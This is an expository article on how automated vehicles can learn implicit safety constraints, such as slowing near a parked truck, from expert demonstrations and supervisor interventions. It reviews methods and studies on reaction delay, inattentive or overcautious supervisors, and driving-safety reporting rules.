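### Prohibitions that nobody is tempted to break

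Experts reveal a constraint only when it changes how they drive. A driver who turns right at the blocked corner slows to 20 km/h for the bend, whether or not they are worried about hidden cyclists. A driver stuck behind a bus also passes the corner slowly. Their recordings are consistent with any speed limit of 20 km/h or more, or with no limit at all.

In Scobee and Sastry's own test, for example, simulated agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right under several prohibitions, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. After 100 demonstrations the algorithm had not detected this ban, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway. The omission is harmless with this goal but would matter if the goal were moved to the top left.

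When the data don't determine whether an action is forbidden, the software needs a default. Liu and colleagues show three different sets of walls that all explain the same detour, and describe the common practice of preferring the smallest set that accounts for the expert's behaviour. This keeps the car from treating every untried action as forbidden, but it is rather permissive for a safety requirement, because a real prohibition counts as absent until someone has given something up to obey it.

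A better remedy is to collect demonstrations in which the expert has an incentive to violate the constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes software that chooses where each demonstration starts and ends. The software represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. It finds a place on the likely boundary where the uncertainty is greatest, then chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should run along the boundary there.

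In simulations with a simple wheeled vehicle and three differently shaped obstacles, the method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when starts and goals were chosen randomly. For a simulated quadcopter, it classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choices. Most of the mistakes in the vehicle tests were near the edges of the obstacles, where a planner that minimizes travel time will route the vehicle, so a gain of a few percentage points is more useful than it looks.

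However, an optimisation program produced these simulated demonstrations, and the software had the exact objective that the program minimised. Qiu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm but reported no accuracy figure for it, and none of their experiments involved road traffic. For the truck, an informative demonstration would be a straight crossing on green, with no queue and a driver who is running late, since little besides caution would then keep the driver from going faster.

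### When the driver's goals are unknown

The software can treat a slow crossing as evidence of a constraint only if it has data on the driver's other preferences, which ordinary traffic recordings don't include.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* avoids having to guess them. Its method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by the average totals of its features, $\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, such as the distance driven above a certain speed. It then accepts only policies whose totals are a mixture of the demonstrated ones:

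$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

If the unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$ and budget $\beta$, every such mixture is safe. Each demonstration satisfies $w\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le\beta$, and an average of numbers that are at most $\beta$ is also at most $\beta$. This holds for any $w$ and any driver rewards, so the software doesn't have to learn the constraint or the rewards. The paper also proves that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because any policy outside the set violates some constraint that all the demonstrations satisfy.

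The guarantee depends on the features. Suppose the only feature is average speed at junctions, half the junctions are blocked, and drivers pass open ones at 50 km/h and blocked ones at 30 km/h. A car that passed open junctions at 30 km/h and blocked ones at 50 km/h would have the same average, 40 km/h, so CoCoRL would accept it. A separate feature for speed at blocked junctions would fix this, but the engineers would have to think of including it.

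In the driving experiment, a simulated car at a four-way intersection could turn left, turn right or go straight. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies that were both safe and efficient. When the set of acceptable policies was small, the optimiser occasionally failed to find one, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. CoCoRL still kept to the constraints when the demonstrations included only turns and the car had to go straight. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, because crashes also reduced the reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with getting through quickly.

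Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour can't really generalise and may do very badly at a new task. They assume instead that the software knows the reward for each task and has a set of plausible constraints to choose from. Several experts pursue different goals under the same constraint, and the software looks for one constraint that explains the reward they all gave up.

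They tested this in a maze with ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. The simulated robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. The software inferred extra walls when it learned from only one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and combining the ten also failed. When the software learned from all the tasks together, it recovered approximately the right maze.

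In the parked truck example, the tasks could differ in how rushed the driver is. If drivers still slow down for the truck when this means missing the green light and waiting forty seconds, a mild preference for slow driving can't explain their behavior. A very large penalty for not slowing down still could, however many tasks the software learns from, so the developers have to choose between that penalty and a hard constraint.

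How many tasks would pin the constraint down completely? Kim and colleagues prove that it is enough to have as many different experts as there are state–action pairs, each acting optimally and each held back by the constraint. Even a crude model of the junction, with 20 distances, 10 speeds and 3 actions, would need 600. They regard exact recovery as a red herring in realistic problems, because a car needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might take it. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the software can estimate how well each candidate constraint performs from a number of tasks on the order of

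$$\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

where $T$ is the length of a drive, $|\mathcal F|$ the number of candidates, $\epsilon$ the acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With $\delta=0.05$, going from a thousand candidates to a million increases the number of tasks by only about 70%, while halving the error quadruples it.

One of their experiments supports this position. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the software no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward. For a car that stays on familiar roads, a slightly wrong constraint may be good enough. But developers want to use learned constraints in new towns and new vehicles, where the tasks may not come from the same distribution.

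### The crash or the last chance to avoid it

The constraint the car learns may also differ in kind from the one the expert has in mind. It could rule out only hitting a cyclist, or also every state in which hitting the cyclist has become inevitable, such as being 5 metres away at 50 km/h. A careful driver avoids both the collision and these states, so recordings of safe driving fit either constraint.

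*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that demonstrations cannot show whether an expert is avoiding the failure set or the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened. The tube contains these states and all others from which failure is unavoidable, so it is the complement of the safe set. An expert who never fails must have stayed out of the tube, because entering it makes failure unavoidable. An expert who stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. The two rules therefore allow exactly the same driving, and the best policy under one is also the best under the other.

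Qadri and colleagues then show that the usual method finds the tube. Under ideal conditions, a classifier that compares the learner's states with the expert's gives each state $s$ the cost

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. The cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube. No real driver does that, but demonstrations from many tasks come closer.

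The test used a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car was agile, and the other had less than half as much control over its speed and steering. The software learned a larger forbidden region for the less agile car, although the obstacle was the same. Both learned regions resembled the tube that a separate program had calculated for each car.

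The tube depends on the vehicle, so the learned constraint does too. Suppose the software has learned from a car that brakes at 6 m/s². With 15 metres of visible road and a one-second reaction time, the stopping-distance formula gives a safe approach speed of 31 km/h. For a truck that brakes at only 3 m/s², the same formula gives

$$v=3\left(\sqrt{1^2+\frac{2\times15}{3}}-1\right)\approx6.9\text{ m/s},$$

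or 25 km/h. If engineers simply copy the car's limit, the truck will approach at 31 km/h and still be doing about 22 km/h when it reaches the person.

The truck is safe if its planner receives the whole learned region instead of a single number. The region contains every combination of distance and speed from which the car could not have stopped. To stay out of it, the truck has to plan ahead for its own weaker brakes, so it slows to 25 km/h. The region rules out nothing that the truck could safely do, because the car brakes better and could have stopped from any state in which the truck still can. Qadri and colleagues say that moving a constraint to a less agile vehicle in this way can make the vehicle overcautious, but their own proof seems to imply that the truck would be exactly as cautious as it needs to be.

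A constraint learned on the truck makes the car overcautious. The car would take such corners at 25 km/h when 31 km/h is safe, and lose roughly another second at each. Similarly, a limit learned from human drivers is too low for software that reacts faster, and one learned on dry roads is too high in the rain.

Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints worked for simulated agents with different bodies, which seems to contradict this. But Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often use very agile agents. If an agent can stop or turn almost instantly, unlike a car at 50 km/h, failure becomes unavoidable only just before it happens, so the tube is nearly the same as the failure set.

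Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from several different vehicles and forbidding only what all of them avoid. They have not tested this, and it would not help much with the car and the truck. The truck must avoid everything the car must avoid, so the overlap is just the car's region. The method needs at least one very agile vehicle, or vehicles that are good at different things, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well.

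They also suggest learning the constraint in terms of features that do not depend on the vehicle. For blocked corners, engineers could use the spare distance, which is the length of visible road minus the distance the vehicle needs to stop. The spare distance is zero for the car at 31 km/h and for the truck at 25 km/h, so the rule "keep the spare distance above zero" suits both.

### A perfect score against the wrong constraint

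Several constraints can fit the same driving, so a good fit is weak evidence that the software has found the right one. *DRIVE* learned from drone recordings of traffic at an intersection. It gives each change from one moment to the next a score $\phi$, which is low if human drivers often make such a change, and its planner accepts only changes that score at most 0.05. Without retraining, the system violated the learned constraint 0.00% of the time on recordings from a roundabout and a motorway.

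This figure is weak evidence that the constraint is right. The planner enforces the same constraint that the test measures, so a planner with a badly wrong constraint could score just as well. Four planning methods that the researchers compared at the intersection all had violation rates below 0.1%. The researchers also wrote a rule by hand that required the car to stay at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead. *DRIVE*'s planner was supposed to treat this rule as a hard constraint, but broke it 1.2% to 4.7% of the time, depending on the recordings.

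A better test would use data that wasn't used in training. In a simulator, researchers can compare the learned constraint with the one they programmed. On the road, they can check whether the learned constraint predicts new interventions, preferably at corners and speeds where the remaining candidates disagree. If one candidate sets the limit at 30 km/h and another at 45, a few approaches at 40 would do more to distinguish them than any number at 50, where both predict an intervention.

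### What interventions add

Liu and colleagues see learning from interventions as useful mainly where people can't operate a system well enough to demonstrate the task. Most people can drive, so for cars the advantage is that an intervention directly marks behaviour the supervisor refused. A demonstration shows only what the expert chose, and the software has to infer from the reward what the expert refused. When the supervisor stops a car that is about to pass the truck at 50 km/h, the software can conclude that they objected without assuming that they were in a hurry.

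The car can also drive in ways that no expert would demonstrate. In the earlier example, ten drives at 30 km/h left it unclear whether 20 km/h was forbidden or merely slow. If the car passes the truck at 20 km/h and an attentive supervisor doesn't intervene, that one drive shows that 20 km/h is allowed. If the limit is somewhere between 20 and 50 km/h and the supervisor is perfectly consistent, five approaches at different, well-chosen speeds would narrow it down to within 1 km/h.

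An intervention alone doesn't show whether the supervisor objected to a danger or to an uncomfortable ride. Developers could again use many tasks to tell the two apart, by comparing trips on which slowing down causes little delay with trips on which it means missing a green light. A supervisor who brakes at blocked corners on both kinds of trip probably cares about more than comfort.

The dependence on the vehicle also carries over, and interventions may make it worse. Supervisors act before a crash becomes unavoidable, so they mark the tube plus a margin they choose based on what they believe about the brakes. A truck that copied the supervisor's braking point, 40 metres from the junction, would have only 25 metres to slow from 50 to 25 km/h. It would have to brake at 2.9 m/s², almost as hard as it can, on every approach to a blocked corner.

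## Late, missing, overcautious and conflicting interventions

A log can show that the brake pedal moved 40 metres before the junction, but not where the supervisor decided to press it. If they need a second to react, then at 50 km/h they decided 14 metres earlier, 54 metres from the junction. On another day the same person may not notice the truck, or may brake for one that hides nothing. A colleague may think 45 km/h is slow enough. Most of the methods described so far assume that supervisors are more reliable than this.

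### Reaction delay

Most measurements of reaction time in automated cars run from the alarm asking the driver to take over to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, and the manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In 520 cases from the research literature, the average was 2.72 seconds. Because of this difference, Liang and colleagues warn that times measured in simulators may not apply to real cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels 16 metres in 1.14 seconds and 38 metres in 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a correction for reaction time based on the average will be far too small for them.

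No alarm warns the supervisor about the parked truck. A supervisor who has been watching it for several seconds can choose where to brake, and may press the pedal well under a second after deciding. One who looks up from a phone has to understand the scene first. The published averages therefore probably overstate the delay for an attentive supervisor and understate it for a distracted one.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines unprompted takeovers on ordinary roads. The dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The detailed analysis covers 6,206 of these, leaving out takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched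 off. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, or about a metre at 50 km/h, so it makes little difference which of the two moments the software treats as the start of the intervention.

More importantly, danger often increases after the human takes over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Software that labels everything before a takeover as bad and everything after it as good would mislabel many of these moments.

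The simplest correction is to move each intervention back by a fixed reaction time, but this can also change what the software infers about the supervisor's beliefs. The supervisor in the earlier example braked 40, 34 and 30 metres from an imagined cyclist at 50, 40 and 30 km/h, and so seemed to judge the brakes correctly (6 m/s²) and to want 24 metres to spare. If they take a second to react, they decided to brake at 54, 45 and 38 metres, which fits someone who thinks the car can brake at only 4 m/s² and wants about 30 metres to spare. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the developers would have to measure the reaction time separately, for example by asking the supervisor to brake at a signal on a test track.

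Delays also change as the car improves. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that people who trust a car may wait to see whether it recovers from a small mistake. They assume that the supervisor adds up the cost $c$ of the car's recent mistakes and steps in when the total exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. This threshold is higher when the supervisor is distracted or trusts the car. People can't state $\alpha$ precisely, but they usually know afterwards whether they were late, so the supervisor rates each intervention from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash, or a takeover too late to save the car).

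The software uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. Suppose stretch $i$ led to an intervention and stretch $j$ did not. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during $i$ as during $j$, then

$$\sum_{i}c>\alpha_i\ge\alpha_j\ge\sum_{j}c,$$

so $i$ must have been worse. If the supervisor was less tolerant during $i$, the software draws no conclusion, because they might simply have been paying more attention.

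Human supervisors trained cars this way in a simple driving simulator. On a four-lane road, the car failed (crashed or left its permitted path) in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning, and it drove about 5% slower than the HG-DAgger car. The improvement was much smaller at an intersection where the car had to turn left across traffic, with a failure rate of 40%, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger and 44% for Expert Intervention Learning. When the software used a delay level set in advance instead of the supervisors' ratings, the failure rate on the four-lane road rose from 34% to 58%.

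Like Expert Intervention Learning, this method would search the stretch before the intervention in the parked truck case and miss the corner. The scale also has no rating for "nothing has gone wrong yet". Developers could add one and have the software search the planned path in those cases.

Pronovost and colleagues tested fixed delays with their simulated lunar lander. When each intervention came 32 steps late, the success rate of RLIF, which learns only from the penalty, fell from 62% to 1%. RIFT, which also stays close to the original policy, succeeded 99% of the time. Staying close to the original policy would help less at the truck, where that policy is to hold 50 km/h.

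### What silence means

Suppose a supervisor brakes at 60% of the corners where the car violates their constraint. If the passes are independent, the chance that the supervisor does nothing on five violations in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 0.01. Five passes without an intervention would then be good evidence that the car is driving acceptably.

But the passes may not be independent. Suppose the supervisor doesn't watch the road at all on a third of their shifts, and brakes at 90% of violations on the others. The average is still 60%, but the chance of five silent passes in one shift is now

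$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\times0.1^5\approx0.33.$$

If the supervisor also brakes needlessly on 5% of acceptable passes on average, five passes without an intervention favour "acceptable" over "violation" by about 76 to 1 if the passes are independent. If one person supervised all five in the same shift, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1. Software that assumes independence would therefore treat weak evidence as strong. Expert Intervention Learning has this problem because it counts each moment without an intervention as approval.

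Studies of ordinary drivers suggest long periods of inattention are common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed three groups of drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that this group was highly distracted from the start, while the other two became less attentive in the second part of the month. Professional test drivers presumably do better because they are trained and have a duty to watch the road, but they also spend far more hours watching a car that seldom requires intervention.

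A car can record whether its driver is paying attention, but some measures are easy to fool. In a second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. IIHS reports that many quickly learned the timing of the car's attention reminders, so touching the wheel every few seconds may show only that the driver knows when the next reminder is due. Eye-tracking cameras give better evidence, although a driver can look at a parked truck without thinking about the street behind it.

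Whether a driver intervenes also depends on how the car responds to manual steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering. Two fleets with equally cautious supervisors could therefore record different numbers of interventions at the same corner.

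Pronovost and colleagues found that missed interventions did little harm in simulation. RIFT landed successfully 95% of the time even when the supervisor had a 99% chance of missing a violation at each step. However, the misses were independent from one step to the next, so the supervisor would still catch about 63% of violations that lasted 100 steps. A human supervisor who is reading a message misses many steps in a row and can miss the whole violation.

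Developers can deal with shared inattention fairly easily by having different people supervise the same corner. If five people, each inattentive on a third of their shifts, make one pass each, the chance that none of them reacts to a violation falls back to 0.01. The software can also give a lack of intervention little weight when the supervisor was looking away from the road, and more weight when the supervisor had intervened elsewhere a few minutes earlier.

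### Braking more than necessary

People also brake when the car would have managed by itself, as participants in the safe-set study did when robots turned late. On real roads, Wang and Zhou compared how hard drivers braked after a takeover with the least braking that would have avoided hitting the vehicle ahead. Drivers generally braked harder than this minimum, but that doesn't make them overcautious, because the minimum is calculated as if they react instantly and the other vehicle holds its speed.

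Wang and Zhou also examined whether people take over when a car doesn't drive as a person would. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, and used it to calculate how a person would have driven in the second before each moment of assisted driving. They then compared how fast the gap ahead was closing, relative to its length, with the model's prediction. When the gap was closing 1 percentage point per second faster than predicted, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher, other things being equal. This measure added little to the accuracy of their takeover predictions, so it is at most a small part of the explanation. But the result fits the idea that some drivers take over because the car brakes later than they would, even if it would have stopped in time.

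If the car learns to avoid every intervention, including the needless ones, it loses time. With the earlier figures, passing a blocked corner at 31 km/h adds about 1.5 seconds to the trip, and passing it at 20 km/h adds about 4. Over ten such corners, a supervisor who wants 20 km/h makes the trip about 25 seconds longer than one who accepts 31 km/h.

Slowing also increases the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a van is following 14 metres back, a gap of one second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes exactly as the car did. The gap shrinks by the speed the car loses multiplied by the reaction time. If the car slows to 31 km/h, the gap shrinks by 8 metres and 6 remain. If it slows to 20 km/h, little more than a metre remains, and if it stops, the van hits it. Gentle braking helps because the van's driver can then brake harder than the car and regain some of the distance.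 The car should therefore learn the supervisor's lower speed but start slowing earlier, without copying any sudden braking.

Training can also exaggerate caution. Pronovost and colleagues found that software treating an intervention as the end of the task loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Their program therefore learned to avoid interventions above all else, even when the penalty for one was zero, and its success rate collapsed. They prevented this by treating the intervention as a break in the recording and estimating the reward that would have followed.

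In the same simulations, needless interventions were a problem mainly when they were extremely common. RIFT still succeeded 91% of the time when the supervisor stopped about 90% of good landings, but only 61% of the time when the supervisor stopped 99% of them. Each needless stop also deprived the program of data from the rest of the landing. In another test, the supervisor objected to descents that an expert would make. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. A car trained by an overcautious supervisor might similarly end up slow but still useful, provided that something in its training besides the interventions encourages it to reach its destination.

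While driving, the car should always respond to the supervisor's brake, because the supervisor may have seen someone the car hasn't detected. Developers can decide later what the car should learn from the intervention. Even an intervention that is nearly always unnecessary can be worth learning from. By the earlier calculation, slowing down for 1.5 seconds is worthwhile if it prevents one serious collision in 2.4 million passes, as long as it doesn't cause as much harm through rear-end collisions. No supervisor could show that the risk is that low, and developers would need a great deal of data to do so.

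The case for deferring to the supervisor is strongest when they may have information the car lacks, such as that a school behind the hedge is about to let out. It is weaker when the developers can check the supervisor's reason and find it mistaken. If someone brakes only because they think the car's brakes are weak, demonstrating the brakes on a test track is a better response than lowering the car's speed limit.

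### Supervisors who disagree

Suppose three supervisors accept at most 25, 31 and 45 km/h at the parked truck. The average is 34 km/h, which is too fast for two of them. Averaging makes sense if all three want the same speed and brake at different points only because of reaction time and chance, but much less sense if they disagree about the risk.

Taking the strictest limit satisfies every supervisor's safety requirement, but the cars would then slow down as the company hired more supervisors, even if the roads were no more dangerous. If supervisors' limits follow a normal distribution with a mean of 35 km/h and a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the strictest limit will average about 27 km/h among 10 supervisors, 22 among 100, and 19 among 1,000.

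The car could instead learn a separate constraint for each person. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robots, including one that helps people eat. Engineers write fixed constraints that keep the robot from colliding with things, and the software learns personal ones within them, such as how much of the user's view the arm may block. When exploring, the robot chooses the options it is least sure the user will like, but only from those that satisfy the fixed constraints. In an online study, 60 people significantly preferred its choices to those of a version that didn't adapt to them.

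The stopping-distance formula could set a fixed limit of 31 km/h for the car, which personal limits could lower but not raise. The table shows the speed, in km/h, at which each supervisor's car would then pass the truck.

| Supervisor's own limit | Averaging | Strictest | Personal limit under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| 31 | 34 | 25 | 31 |
| 45 | 34 | 25 | 31 |

Silver and colleagues did not test driving, and their learned constraints concern one user's comfort and abilities. At a blocked corner, most of the risk falls on the person behind the truck, who has no say in the supervisor's preferences. This is a good reason to keep the cap. A robotaxi also has no regular supervisor, so the whole fleet needs a common rule.

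Modelling each supervisor separately can help developers distinguish shared safety constraints from personal habits. A supervisor who brakes ten metres earlier than the others everywhere, including at open junctions, is probably acting from habit. If all the supervisors brake earlier at corners where the view is blocked than at open ones, they probably share a constraint, even if they disagree about the exact speed.

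Some disagreements between supervisors come from differences between places. A supervisor in a city where cyclists often ride through red lights has good reason to demand a lower speed than a colleague in a city where they rarely do, and an average of the two speeds would suit neither city. If developers can measure the local rate of red-light running, the software should treat it as a feature. Developers should also be wary of applying one region's data to another. Most of Wang and Zhou's recordings, for example, come from North America.

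### Rare events and missing records

Even a perfect supervisor can provide little evidence about rare dangers. If an event has probability $p$ on each pass and the passes are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ passes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p\approx\frac3n,$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 passes without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3%. If the supervisor notices only 60% of violations, 100 silent passes are worth about 60 watched ones, and the bound rises to 5%.

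To show that fewer than one pass in 2.4 million would lead to a collision, a fleet would need about 7 million passes without a collision. For comparison, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers the year to November 2025. If the cars had passed one blocked corner per mile, that year of testing by all the companies combined would have been just about enough. But the companies use different software and update it often, so the passes would not all have tested the same system.

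The annual reports behind that figure also recorded the location and circumstances of each disengagement, in which the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited the term to cases where the technology failed or safe operation required switching it off. The California DMV later described the same rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Because these definitions differ, it is hard to know how many interventions like the one at the truck the reports contain. The DMV also warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

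California has since abandoned disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others in stages. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and stuck driverless cars, as well as collisions and miles driven. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that it wants data on real failures that companies' cautious testing practices don't distort. This is reasonable for a regulator, since under the old reports a company whose test drivers stepped in early would seem to have worse software.

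However, the cautious interventions are the useful ones for studying implicit constraints, and the new reports will mostly omit them. The supervisor at the truck was not responding to a system failure. Slowing from 50 to 31 km/h in 25 metres requires braking at 2.3 m/s², but the California DMV proposed in February to define hard braking as at least 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The proposal also covers only roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), so even an emergency stop at this junction would not count as a hard-braking event.
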